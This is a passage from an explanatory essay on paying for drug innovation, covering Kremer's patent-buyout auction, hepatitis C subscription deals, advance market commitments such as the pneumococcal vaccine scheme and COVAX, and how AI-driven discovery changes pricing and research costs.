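4. The owner accepts or refuses. An owner that refuses keeps the patent, as under present law.
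5. If the owner accepts, the government holds a lottery. Usually the patent becomes free for anyone to use, but in a small share of cases the highest bidder gets it and pays the second-highest bid.

Without the lottery, bidders would never have to pay, so their bids would reveal little about the patent's value. An essay in Slate gives the example of a biased coin that puts the patent in the public domain nine times out of ten. Charging the winner the second-highest bid also encourages honest bids, because a company that bids less than the patent is worth to it might lose the patent and would not lower the price it pays if it won.

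Suppose the owner of the invented drug applies on the day sales begin, with ten years of protection left. Bidders would value the patent at about $1.6 billion, and with a markup of two, the government would offer $3.2 billion. Nine times out of ten, other makers could then copy the drug, its price would fall to $100, and 900,000 people a year would get it. One time in ten, the highest bidder would pay the government about $1.6 billion and keep charging $550.

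The contract would also have to end the drug's data exclusivity, or the government might pay for the patent without lowering the price.

### Why pay more than the patent is worth?

The markup is meant to bring the inventor's reward closer to the invention's social value. Kremer starts from studies of the returns on research, including one of 17 innovations that earned 25% a year for their owners and 56% for society. He concludes that social returns are at least twice private returns. Lower prices would let more people use each invention, which raises the ratio to 2.5. He also guesses that a quarter of research money is spent on wasteful copying of existing products. Excluding this raises the ratio for original research to 3.33, but he generally uses the more cautious figure of two.

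A markup also helps when the owner knows more about the drug than bidders do. Suppose the owner knows the patent's exact value, while bidders know only that it lies between $1.2 billion and $2 billion, with every value equally likely. If the government paid no markup, owners would accept a bid of $1.6 billion only for patents worth less than that, which would be worth $1.4 billion on average. Bidders would offer less, more owners would refuse, and bids would keep falling until they reached $1.2 billion and almost nobody sold.

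With a markup of two, a bid of $1.6 billion produces an offer of $3.2 billion. That is more than the patent could be worth to its owner, so every owner accepts and bidders have no reason to fear that only low-value patents will be sold. Kremer shows that a markup of two is always enough if the possible values are evenly spread. It may not be enough if most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal.

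### What the purchase costs taxpayers

Buying a patent moves money from taxpayers to the inventor, so the payment is not a loss to society. But raising the money has a cost, because taxes discourage some work and investment. The table uses an assumed cost of 30 cents per dollar raised and spreads the price of the example drug's patent over the patent's ten remaining years.

| Per year | Bought at private value | Bought at a markup of two |
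|---|---|---|
| Payment to the owner | $202.5 million | $405 million |
| Extra cost of raising the tax | $60.75 million | $121.5 million |
| Lost benefit recovered | $101.25 million | $101.25 million |
| Net gain or loss | $40.5 million gain | $20.25 million loss |

Buying a patent at its private value pays for itself, as does buying it at a markup of up to about 1.67. At a markup of two, the purchase is worthwhile only if the higher reward also leads to more invention.

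It might not take many extra drugs to cover the losses. The loss over ten years on each drug bought at a markup of two is worth about $160 million today. Suppose the higher reward leads to one extra drug like it, which patients use for 20 years. The benefit would be worth about $5.1 billion on the day sales begin. A company would spend at most $3.2 billion developing the drug to earn that reward. Even if it spent that much and the tax cost was nearly $1 billion, about $1 billion would be left, so one extra drug for every six purchases would cover the losses.

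Six purchases at that markup would add about $9.6 billion to inventors' rewards. If each additional drug requires $2.5 billion in extra revenue, as Dubois and colleagues estimated, that would produce almost four more drugs, but only if companies expected the markup before they started their research.

The calculation changes if taxpayers already pay for the drug. A public health service that buys 450,000 courses at $550 spends $247.5 million a year. For $292.5 million, it could buy the patent at its private value and supply 900,000 courses at $100 each. Treating the extra 450,000 patients would cost it $45 million, or $100 each.

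### Keeping the bids honest

Kremer regards collusion as perhaps the main weakness of his plan. If the government pays twice a patent's estimated value, a drug's owner who bribes bidders to raise the estimate by $1 billion receives an extra $2 billion. The accomplice who wins the auction has only a one-in-ten chance of having to overpay by $1 billion.

He suggests basing the offer on the third-highest bid, raised by the usual gap between the third-highest and highest bids. To inflate the price, the owner would then have to bribe three companies instead of one, and any of them might report it. Bidders would have to disclose their ties to the owner. The owner could not pay them or buy the patent back. Officials could also track which companies regularly bid more than patents turned out to be worth.

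If the agency suspected that a bid was inflated, it could sometimes make the bidder pay it. For example, if it thought a patent was worth $1.6 billion and someone bid $2.4 billion, it could skip the lottery, buy the patent for slightly more than $1.6 billion and make the bidder pay $2.4 billion. As a further safeguard, Kremer suggests capping the price at a multiple of the drug's earlier sales, or at the number of patients treated after the purchase times an official estimate of the benefit to each. Either cap would give the owner a reason to inflate the sales figures, and the second would bring back some of the official judgement that the auction was meant to avoid.

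### Drugs that compete with each other

Many drugs have close substitutes, such as the antidepressants Prozac and Zoloft, and separate lotteries would underpay their inventors. Suppose bidders for one drug's patent expect an equally good rival soon. If the rival became free to copy while the first drug stayed under patent, competition would wipe out the first drug's profit. With a nine-in-ten chance of that happening, bidders would offer at most about $160 million for a patent otherwise worth $1.6 billion.

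Kremer proposes holding one lottery for the patents on two substitute drugs, so that either both become free to use or both go to their highest bidders. A winning bidder might still face a rival, but not one that the same lottery had just made free. The owner of a patent still in private hands can ask to join the lottery when a substitute comes up for auction. Officials do not have to decide whether the two drugs compete, because adding an unrelated patent does no harm.

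Patents that are worth much more together than separately create the opposite problem. Suppose the drug needs two patents, one on the molecule and one on its formulation, worth $160 million each alone and $1.6 billion together. If the government buys them separately, bidders for each patent will expect the other to become free to use, so they will value the one they are bidding on at up to $1.44 billion. If the government pays twice what bidders think the patents are worth, the pair could cost about $5.8 billion instead of $3.2 billion, and companies would have a reason to split their inventions into as many patents as possible. Kremer would therefore buy such patents as a set.

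### Could sales set the price?

A government could let people buy a drug cheaply and pay the inventor according to how many people buy it, instead of asking bidders what the drug is worth. In a model by Chari and colleagues, prizes alone are the best policy if the inventor cannot influence the sales figures. If the inventor can manipulate the figures at no cost, prizes are useless and only patents work. Between those extremes, the best policy may combine the two.

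An inventor could inflate its sales by secretly buying its own product. If the government paid it $450 for each course of a drug sold at $100, the inventor would gain $350 on every course it bought and threw away. It could also offer hospitals discounts on its other drugs in return for larger orders. Chari and colleagues make the same criticism of Kremer's auction, where an accomplice's bid could give a false signal of the patent's value. Their result makes buyouts more promising for prescription drugs than for many other products, because health systems can check sales against patients' records.

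The model in *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virag, 2014) is later and more favourable to buyouts. It uses sales both during the patent's life and after the government has bought it. Even with manipulation taken into account, the best policy in the model often includes a buyout. The invented drug shows why both sets of sales figures help. It sells 450,000 courses at $550 under patent and 900,000 at $100 afterwards. If demand follows a straight line between those points, officials can calculate that the purchase recovered $101.25 million a year. They still have to estimate how much more than $550 some patients would have paid.

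Weyl and Tirole (2012) give a reason to keep some of the monopoly price in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay*. Consider two products that cost almost nothing to make. A million people would use the first if it were free, and the most each would pay ranges evenly from zero to $1,000. Four million would use the second if it were free, but the most each would pay ranges evenly from zero to only $50. A prize based on the number of users would pay the second inventor four times as much, although the first product is worth five times as much to its users ($500 million against $100 million). Monopoly profits would be $250 million for the first and $50 million for the second, which ranks them correctly.

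A high price helps separate valuable inventions from merely popular ones, but it also reduces the use of every invention. In Weyl and Tirole's model, the best price is always below the monopoly price, and it is above the cost of production as long as giving every inventor the same prize would do more harm than good. The best price is higher when inventors respond strongly to rewards and when inventions differ widely in quality.

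They consider the argument weaker for medicines than for software, because clinical trials can show how much a drug improves health before anyone sees what patients will pay. Kremer's auction also avoids part of the problem, since bidders estimate monopoly profits rather than the number of users. This works only if the bidders can predict demand, which is much harder for a new kind of software than for a drug that has finished its trials.

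### Lump sums for hepatitis C drugs

No government appears to have tried Kremer's auction on a drug. In the nearest recent cases, governments paid a fixed amount for unlimited supplies of hepatitis C drugs. The new pills cure more than 95% of patients, but the first ones had US list prices of up to $84,000 a course. Public insurers often restricted them to people whose livers were already badly damaged.

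Australia agreed to pay several companies about A$1.2 billion for all the hepatitis C treatment it needed from March 2016 to February 2021. *Australia's universal access strategy* (Dore, 2019) describes a confidential yearly spending cap, probably A$200 million to A$250 million, with no limit on patient numbers. Any adult with chronic hepatitis C could get the pills, regardless of liver condition or drug use.

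| Place | Payment | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | About A$1.2 billion over five years | 62,500 people in five years | 82,280 courses by December 2019 |
| Louisiana | Just over $30 million a year for five years | 31,000 people by December 2024 | 30,259 people in the first four years |
| Washington State | A fixed rate for unlimited drugs | 4,900 people in the first year | No significant change in prescriptions |

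Australia originally planned to spend A$1 billion, according to a post on the patient website Hep. The final cost was higher, but the country passed its patient target well before the deal ended. *Assessment of the cost-effectiveness of Australia's risk-sharing agreement* (Scott, Palmer and colleagues, 2021) puts the drug cost at about A$13,190 a course, assuming about 91,000 courses by the end of 2020. A 2019 study, described in Health Policy Watch's *Netflix Pricing Model Eases Australians' Access to Expensive Hepatitis C Drugs*, found that the lump sum had cut the cost per patient by roughly 85%.

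Scott and colleagues also used a model to estimate that the expansion would prevent 8,500 deaths by 2030. They assumed that Australia would otherwise have continued to treat only about 3,500 people a year. This may be too pessimistic, since the government could have bought smaller quantities of the new drugs. The number of people starting treatment fell from 32,650 in 2016 to 11,580 in 2019, although each extra course of drugs was free to the government. The people who were easiest to reach had been treated first, and by the end of 2019 more than half of the people infected in 2015 had not received the new treatment.

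### Louisiana and Washington

Louisiana spent about $35 million in 2018 to treat roughly 1,000 people for hepatitis C (Penn LDI, *Progress of “Netflix” subscription model negotiations to pay for HCV Treatment*). In July 2019 it made a five-year deal with Asegua Therapeutics, a subsidiary of the drug company Gilead. The state capped its spending at the 2018 level and received unlimited drugs for prisoners and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans (Flynn, Lemont and Willage, 2025, *Subscriptions to Prescriptions*). The deal cut the cost per patient from about $35,000 to between $4,000 and $5,000.

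By the end of the fourth year, Louisiana had almost reached the target of 31,000 for the whole programme, as given in HealthPayerIntelligence's *Medicaid Subscription-Based Payment Models Show Mixed Results*. Flynn and colleagues compared Louisiana with a weighted average of other states and estimate that deaths from related diseases fell by 11% to 13%, or 300 to 400 deaths in all. That estimate is less certain than the rise in treatment because it counts all deaths from cirrhosis, liver cancer and some kidney diseases, many of which have other causes, and because most of the period overlaps with the COVID-19 pandemic.

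Washington started a similar subscription at about the same time. Auty, Shafer and Griffith, in *Medicaid Subscription-Based Payment Models*, found that prescriptions rose by 534.5% in Louisiana but did not change significantly in Washington. This is partly because Louisiana dropped its restrictions on who could get the drugs when the deal began, whereas Washington had done so in 2016. Hep reports that Louisiana's increase was still 180% after the researchers allowed for this. The subscription therefore seems to have helped in Louisiana, but cheap drugs did little in Washington, which had already treated many of its easier patients and did not find enough new ones.

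### How a subscription differs from a buyout

A subscription leaves the patent with the company, so other makers still cannot copy the drug. Only the government's patients benefit, and the government has to negotiate again when the contract ends. But it does not need to find a new manufacturer or obtain the company's know-how, so subscriptions could be the better choice for antibodies and other products that are hard to copy.

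The price depends on bargaining. The invented drug's owner would want at least $292.5 million a year to supply 900,000 courses, enough to cover production and replace its $202.5 million profit. Ignoring the cost of raising taxes, patients and taxpayers together would be better off than at the old price if they paid less than about $394 million. The two sides would bargain over the difference of $101.25 million, which is the same gain that a buyout recovers. Flynn and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which a company with no competitors takes all of that gain. Louisiana could get a low price because three companies were selling ten similar drugs, and each could lose the whole state's business to a rival.

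Some members of Congress want a national version. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would spend $5.5 billion on five-year drug subscriptions and nearly $4.3 billion on grants, many of them to clinics and prisons, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill to eliminate hepatitis C unveiled in House* (2026). Its sponsors expect net savings of $6.6 billion over ten years from avoided illness. Roll Call's *Cassidy’s hepatitis C bill delayed over CBO score* (2026) reports that a similar Senate bill stalled because the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost more than its sponsors had hoped.

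A writer for the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, has proposed using Kremer's method to buy a patent on semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug. Bidders would have years of sales figures, and the drug has already completed its trials. But semaglutide competes with tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells under patent. Cheap copies of semaglutide would draw patients away from tirzepatide, even if tirzepatide suited some of them better, much as the free daguerreotype drew photographers away from Talbot. A fair scheme would let Lilly enter its own patent in the same lottery, which could greatly increase the cost.

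### Pricing what AI finds

Kremer's auction works best for approved drugs, because bidders can study the trial results. AI companies also hold patents on many untested molecules, which are much harder to price. Suppose a molecule has a 6% chance of becoming a drug worth $1.6 billion and is otherwise worthless. Leaving aside the cost of trials, bidders would offer up to $96 million, and a government using a markup of two would then offer $192 million.

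If the owner's AI system could predict perfectly which molecules would work, the owner would accept the offer only for those that wouldn't. Bidders would realise this and stop bidding. Persuading the owner to sell the good molecules would take a markup of almost 17, and at that markup the government would overpay enormously for the rest. No system can predict trial results that well today, but even predictions far short of perfect would make the auction work badly if they were much better than the bidders' own.

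Paying the same sum for every promising molecule would be worse. AI can produce millions of plausible structures, so companies would collect the money for compounds they never expected to work. Weyl and Tirole's model shows the danger of such indiscriminate prizes.

Buying the patent on an untested molecule and letting anyone use it could also stop the molecule's development, because a company is less likely to pay for trials if rivals can copy the result. If data exclusivity kept rivals out, patients would still pay the high price for several years. A government would do better to buy the patent after the drug is approved, or to pay for the trials itself.

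Bids may also be too low if one drug company can predict a drug's sales much better than the others. The others will fear winning only when that company thinks the patent is overpriced, so they will bid cautiously. Suppose the government normally adds 20% to the third-highest bid and then doubles the total. The owner of a patent worth $1.6 billion would refuse to sell if the third-highest bid fell below about $667 million. The doubling leaves room for fairly large errors, but the government could no longer rely on the usual gap between bids to decide how much to add.

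The government could narrow the difference by requiring owners to give every bidder their full trial data and by paying for an independent forecast for all of them. Kremer's rule on disclosing financial ties should also cover companies that supply prediction software. Otherwise, a company like OpenAI, which has talked about taking royalties on drugs, could advise the bidders while owning a share of what they were bidding for.

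If AI produces more good drugs, funders will have to turn away more patent owners. A budget of $10 billion would buy about six patents like the hypothetical drug's at private value, or three at twice private value. Kremer would let the agency choose which patents to buy and cancel a purchase if the price was too high. But if a company had only a one-in-four chance of selling at twice private value, its expected reward would be 1.25 times private value, and it would have a strong reason to lobby the officials who choose.

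An agency could limit the lobbying by announcing in advance which diseases it will cover and how it will rank the drugs. The bids alone are a poor basis for the ranking. If patients' valuations are evenly spread, as they are for the hypothetical drug, every dollar of private value comes with 50 cents of lost benefit, so buying an expensive patent recovers no more benefit per dollar than buying a cheap one. Evidence on the drugs' health effects and on who goes without them would be more useful.

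Buying the patents on a drug like zasocitinib could quickly use up a buyout budget. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for it in 2022, before its phase 3 trials, so the patents are probably worth more now. Even at the 2022 price, a twofold markup would bring the cost to $8 billion. Bristol Myers Squibb could then ask to include the patent on Sotyktu, its rival psoriasis pill, and the government would owe a markup on that as well. The government might help more people by spending the same money on patents for several drugs that treat deadlier diseases, particularly where patients have no good alternative.

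## What have advance purchase commitments achieved?

A patent buyout is no use if nobody has developed the drug. For a disease found mainly in poor countries, a company depends on governments and charities to buy the drug, and they will bargain hard once it exists. By then the company has spent its research money and cannot get it back, so it will accept almost any price above the cost of production. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

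Suppose a variant of the invented drug treats such a disease. A course still costs $100 to make, and a million patients a year need it but can pay almost nothing. A donor values each course at $300, and the drug would cost $1 billion to develop. If the donor paid $300 per course for ten years, the company's profits would be worth about $1.5 billion on the day sales begin. If the two sides instead bargained after the drug was developed and agreed on $200, the profits would be worth about $770 million. A company that expects this will not develop the drug, although the donor would have been better off promising more than $200 in advance.

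### How an AMC answers the problem

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before the research begins, to buy a product if it is developed. Michael Kremer, who designed the patent auction, and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea for vaccines in 2004.

In the example, the donor could put $1.2 billion into a fund and publish a specification for the drug. Any company that met it would receive a top-up of $400 on each of the first three million courses, as long as it never charged more than $100 a course. Three years of top-ups would be worth about $1.09 billion on the day sales begin, enough to cover the development cost. After that, the donor would pay only $100 a course. Over ten years, the donor would still be about $450 million better off.

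The fixed total limits what the donor can lose. The company earns a top-up only when a country orders the drug, so it receives none for a product that nobody wants. The donor must be unable to take the money back, because otherwise it would bargain over each top-up just as it would have bargained over the price.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The first advance market commitment (AMC) was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. That year Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries.

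According to Gavi's website, each manufacturer promised to supply a share of the target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received the same share of the $1.5 billion. A company that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, was entitled to $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of its doses.

| A company promising 50 million doses a year | Doses over ten years | Highest price received | Revenue at that price |
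|---|---|---|---|
| Doses with the top-up | 107 million | $7.00 | $750 million |
| Remaining doses | 393 million | $3.50 | $1,375 million |
| All doses | 500 million | $4.25 on average | $2,125 million |

The top-ups were the smaller part of the cost. Buying the full 200 million doses a year for ten years at $3.50 each would have cost Gavi and the countries receiving the vaccine another $7 billion.

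The original, simpler plan would have paid a top-up on every dose until the fund ran out, whatever the size of the company's factory. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) shows why this would have done little to increase supply. A sole supplier making 50 million doses a year would have collected the whole $1.5 billion in under nine years, and one making 100 million in a little over four. If the fund earned interest in the meantime, the smaller factory would have brought in as much subsidy as the larger one. Under the final terms, a company that doubled its promised supply doubled its share of the fund.

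Their model also shows how the hold-up problem keeps factories too small. Each dose costs *c* to produce and *k* in factory capacity, and the company wins a share *β* of the gains from trade in bargaining. Capacity is worth adding as long as the next dose is worth more than *c* + *k* to the buyer. Without a commitment, the company stops when the next dose is worth *c* + *k*/*β*. If production costs $2, capacity costs $1 and the company wins a quarter of the gains, it will not build capacity for doses worth less than $6, although any dose worth more than $3 would justify the cost.

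### What the pilot achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and suppliers were delivering more than 160 million doses a year. In 2018, nearly half the children in the eligible countries received all three doses, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. These figures come from *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) by Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme. The paper also reports that the vaccine reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

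Those are the effects of the vaccine, and some of the children would have received it without an AMC. To estimate the AMC's effect, Kremer and his co-authors compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

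A comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence. Demand for the two could have differed for many reasons, and Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows what would have happened without the AMC. But the scheme did not need to cause much of the difference to be worthwhile. If it caused only a tenth, each year of healthy life cost roughly $1,250, counting all the top-ups and the extra doses at $3.50. The World Health Organization's standard at the time classed spending as highly cost-effective if a year of healthy life cost less than average income per person, which was $1,638 in the eligible countries when the scheme began.

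The final independent evaluation, summarised by Gavi, compared the vaccine with three others. It concluded that the advance market commitment had probably raised coverage and saved more lives, though demand might have been high anyway because the disease was so common.

### Criticisms of the pilot

The scheme did little to speed up research. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and versions that covered the strains common in developing countries were already in late trials. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) argues that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, and that the AMC gave companies little reason to speed up their research. The final evaluation also found no evidence that the scheme sped up any vaccine in development. It did find that the scheme gave companies the confidence to expand production and led them to develop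 multi-dose vials, which lowered costs. The pilot is therefore good evidence that an AMC can increase production of a nearly finished vaccine, but it hardly tests whether an AMC can lead to a new invention.

MSF also considers the price too high, partly because the designers knew too little about the companies' costs. Pfizer and GSK, the first two suppliers, later accepted $2.90 a dose, and the Serum Institute of India joined as a supplier at about $2. Kremer and his co-authors concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less at the start. They reply that the designers had to consider the lowest price each company would accept, which could be well above its production cost, and that many people would have died if a company had refused.

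The strength of this reply depends on what else the money could have bought. By their calculations, if the money could otherwise have saved years of healthy life at $1,638 each, offering $2 a dose instead of $3.50 would have been a mistake at any risk above 1.5% that the companies would refuse. If it could have saved them at $150 each, the lower offer would have been worth making at any risk up to about 25%. The capped price was still far below the $12 or more a dose that lower-income countries in the Americas paid and the $137 that the US government paid.

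Competition also developed slowly. Pfizer and GSK were the only suppliers until December 2019 and received 82% of the fund, while the Serum Institute was awarded 5%. MSF blames this on the lack of a plan to transfer technology to manufacturers in developing countries. It also points to shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

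Kremer and his co-authors answer that keeping some of the money for later tenders may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter, though it also received direct research funding. If no product exists yet, reserving money for latecomers leaves less to reward the company that succeeds first. A funder then has to choose whether to rely on competition to keep the price down or on a contract with a price cap and penalties for interrupted supply.

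### Distant and nearly finished products

Some of the terms that suited the pneumococcal vaccine would not suit a vaccine that nobody had yet invented. The table lists the main differences described in the two papers by Kremer and his co-authors.

| | Nearly finished product | Distant product |
|---|---|---|
| What the money must achieve | Enough factory capacity | Research, then capacity |
| What matters most in the design | Linking payment to promised supply | A fund large enough to repay the research |
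| What the company knows better than the funder | Its production costs | Whether the science is likely to work |
| How to avoid paying for a poor product | Check it against trial results | Require buyers to pay part of the price |

A simple top-up on each dose does little to expand a factory, but it can work for a product that is still far from ready, because the company only needs to know that the total will cover its research costs.

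A specification is harder to write years in advance, and a product could meet it without being much use. Kremer and colleagues therefore want the receiving countries to pay a small part of the price, which gives them a reason to refuse a product that doesn't work well. The donor is less reliable at refusing, because once it has locked its money in a fund, it may do better by agreeing to buy a useless product and bargaining for a share of the fund than by leaving the money there.

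A commitment to buy a product that is still far from market can even cost the donor less than a commitment to buy one that is nearly ready, despite the extra research needed. Early on, the company knows no more than the donor about what production will cost. Once it knows more, a company with low costs can hold out for the price a high-cost company would need.

However, politicians favour nearly finished products, because their makers have more reason to lobby and the results will arrive while the politicians are still in office. Kremer and his co-authors suggest launching several AMCs at once, some for quick successes and others for distant goals.

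### COVID-19 vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries mostly used advance purchase agreements, in which a buyer orders a fixed quantity from one company before the product is ready. The United States promised three vaccine makers a total of $11.92 billion for 700 million doses (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022, *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic*). By August 2020, before regulators had licensed any vaccine, some rich countries had ordered about five doses per person. They ordered from several companies because they expected some vaccines to fail.

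These orders probably led companies to build more capacity, though governments were also paying for research and speeding up approvals. But they also reserved the first doses for the buyers. Poorer countries relied on COVAX, an international programme that pooled money to buy vaccines. Its fund for 92 lower-income countries was called an advance market commitment (AMC), but Thornton and colleagues explain that it was really a group of advance purchase agreements. Donors knew the name from the pneumococcal scheme, and some already had a budget line for it.

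COVAX hoped to secure 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to *COVID-19 Vaccination in Developing Nations*. It delivered close to 1 billion, according to the evaluation group 3ie. The shortage was worst early on. In the first half of that year, African countries received 18.2 million of the 66 million doses they expected from COVAX, as *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* reports.

RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) found that 88% of high-income countries had begun vaccinating before the first low-income country had any vaccine. It attributes the limited supply before 2022 mainly to heavy dependence on a single source. By 2022 COVAX had more doses than countries wanted and was renegotiating its orders. Even so, it supplied 74% of the doses low-income countries received up to late 2023, so without it many people there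 would have waited even longer.

When factories cannot expand quickly, advance orders mainly determine who is supplied first, and the buyers with money ready will sign first. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, countries with advance agreements left too little manufacturing capacity for others. In the Covid-19 pandemic, COVAX was still raising money while rich countries were placing orders. A fund for poorer countries would need to have its money, and preferably its contracts, in place before the next pandemic. In September 2026, at the opening of talks on the unfinished part of the Pandemic Agreement, almost every regional bloc that spoke called for binding contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

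Buyers who commit early also risk ordering products they won't need. During the Zika epidemic of 2015–16, UNICEF used American money to promise a market for rapid tests. Three products met its standards, and it agreed to buy about 1.2 million tests, but by 2022 no major new outbreak had occurred in which to use them.

### Carbon removal

Technology companies have used advance purchases to create a market for removing carbon dioxide from the air. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and the consulting firm McKinsey pledged $925 million to a joint buyer called Frontier, which was to spend it by 2030. In 2023 Frontier agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million, or about $470 a tonne, to remove 112,000 tonnes. Charm turns plant waste into oil and injects it underground, and it receives the money only as it delivers.

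Frontier calls its carbon removal scheme an advance market commitment, but it negotiates a price with each supplier and does not cap later prices. It hopes costs will eventually fall below $100 a tonne. It mostly specifies results, such as keeping the carbon out of the air for more than 1,000 years, so companies using very different methods can compete.

The pneumococcal vaccine still had a market after the top-ups ended, because countries and donors wanted to protect children. Hardly anyone needs to buy carbon removal for their own benefit, so Frontier's suppliers could lose most of their customers when its money runs out, unless governments require or pay for removal. An AMC for other public goods, such as new materials for cleaner industry, would face the same problem if the cleaner product remained more expensive.

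### Commitments made since 2025

Recent vaccine commitments mostly concern where companies make a vaccine or how much an existing one costs. Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator offers payments to companies that make vaccines in Africa. Under terms that Gavi (2025) put to its board in December, a manufacturer receives one payment when the World Health Organization approves the quality of its vaccine and another for each dose it delivers under a UNICEF tender. Gavi (2026) set out terms in July for an expanded version that would pay Gavi's whole share of the price, so countries would not have to use their main vaccine budgets for these doses.

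In November 2025, Gavi and UNICEF also agreed on a lower future price for R21, a malaria vaccine already in use. UNICEF USA's *Gavi and UNICEF announce equitable pricing deal for malaria vaccine* (2025) puts the savings at up to $90 million, enough for about 30 million more doses.

No government or large funder appears to have made a purchase commitment specifically for AI-discovered products. Funders have little reason to add that restriction, since how a product was discovered makes no difference to patients.

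### Paying for what AI finds

A purchase commitment avoids several problems that AI creates for patents. The funder pays for a product that works, so it does not have to decide whether a person or a machine invented the product. A company could collect the money even if a court struck down its patent, and would have no reason to hide its use of AI. The contract can also require a low price from the first sale.

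The funder does not need to judge an AI company's predictions, because the company bears the cost if its molecule fails. Good predictions make the company more willing to compete, but it cannot use them to sell the funder a bad product, as it could in a patent auction.

A weak patent could still keep the original developer from recovering its costs if the commitment were open to every supplier. Suppose a rival copied the drug in the example and took half the top-ups in the second and third years. The original developer's top-ups would then be worth about $735 million, too little to repay $1 billion in development costs. The funder could prevent this by reserving the top-ups for companies that had run their own trials. Other makers could still sell copies at or below the capped price.

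A funder also has to say in advance what it will pay for, which is easier when the problem is familiar. It could ask for a pill that cures tuberculosis within a month without naming a target or a molecule, and an AI system might find a target that nobody had considered, as Insilico's did for lung fibrosis.

But a commitment that specifies one kind of product can fail to reward a better solution of another kind. Kremer and his co-authors give the example of scientists using genetic modification to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which would make a malaria vaccine unnecessary. Countries would be discouraged from buying the vaccine because they would have to pay part of its price, but the scientists would receive nothing from the fund. A promise to pay for any large fall in malaria cases would include them, though the funder would then have to work out how much of the fall each product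 had caused.

For some discoveries, nobody could have written even a broad specification in advance. Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzyme system had no known function, so no funder could have promised to buy it for a particular use. If someone finds a use for it, a funder could commit to buying a product based on the system, or buy the patent if there is one.

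## If AI makes discovery cheaper, how much reward is still needed?

The reward for a new drug has to repay the cost of developing it, whether the money comes from a patent or a purchase commitment. Drug companies have argued for decades that governments must strengthen protection because research keeps getting slower, riskier and more expensive. In Medicines Law & Policy's *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery* (2025), Christopher Garrison argues that, by the same logic, governments should start to scale protection back if AI makes research faster, less risky and cheaper. How far they could reduce it depends on which costs AI lowers.

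### What a new drug costs

The best-known estimate, by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), used data from ten drug companies and put the cost per approved drug at about $2.56 billion, with $1.10 billion for work before human trials and $1.46 billion for the trials. These figures include spending on failed drugs and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Actual spending was about $1.4 billion, so the cost of capital makes up almost half of the total.

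Researchers still dispute the figure, partly because the companies supplied their data in confidence and outsiders cannot check it. Newer estimates tend to be lower. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites an average of about $879 million, based on data from 2000 to 2018. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the cost of trials alone at $670.8 million, including the costs of failures and capital.

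There is less disagreement about where the money goes. In *Does Pharma Need Patents?* (2025), the legal scholar Talha Syed notes that even the industry's preferred studies attribute about 70% of spending to trials. The trials' share of the $2.56 billion is only 57%, because money spent before trials takes longer to earn a return, which raises its capital cost.

### Cheaper discovery or fewer failures

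If AI halved the cost before trials, the total cost per approved drug would fall from $2.56 billion to about $2.0 billion. If AI also doubled the share of candidates that succeed in trials, a company would need half as many candidates for each approved drug, and the total would fall to about $1.0 billion.

Success in trials matters more than cheap discovery. Doubling the success rate without making discovery cheaper would bring the total cost down to $1.28 billion. If discovery were free, trials at the same success rate would still cost $1.46 billion.

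The trial phase in which success rates improve matters, but these sums treat all improvements as equal. Michael Santoro (2026), in the online magazine ProMarket, gives average costs of $4 million for a phase 1 trial, $13 million for phase 2 and $20 million or more for phase 3. The table combines these costs with the usual success rates for the three phases of 70%, 33% and 25% to 30% (using the midpoint), which *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) quotes from the FDA. The table's totals are far below $1.46 billion because they leave out capital costs and everything before trials.

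| Success rates | Candidates tested per approved drug | Trial spending per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 16 | $279 million |
| Phase 1 rises to 87% | 13 | $267 million |
| Phase 2 doubles to 66% | 8 | $176 million |
| Phase 3 doubles to 55% | 8 | $139 million |

If more drug candidates pass phase 1, a company saves little on trials, because most of the additional ones go on to fail in a more expensive trial. But the company has to discover fewer candidates for each approved drug.

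### How AI-discovered candidates have done

So far, AI seems to have mainly improved success rates in phase 1 trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) studied 75 drug candidates that AI companies had put into trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase 1 results, 21 succeeded (about 87%), but only four of ten succeeded in phase 2, according to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*.

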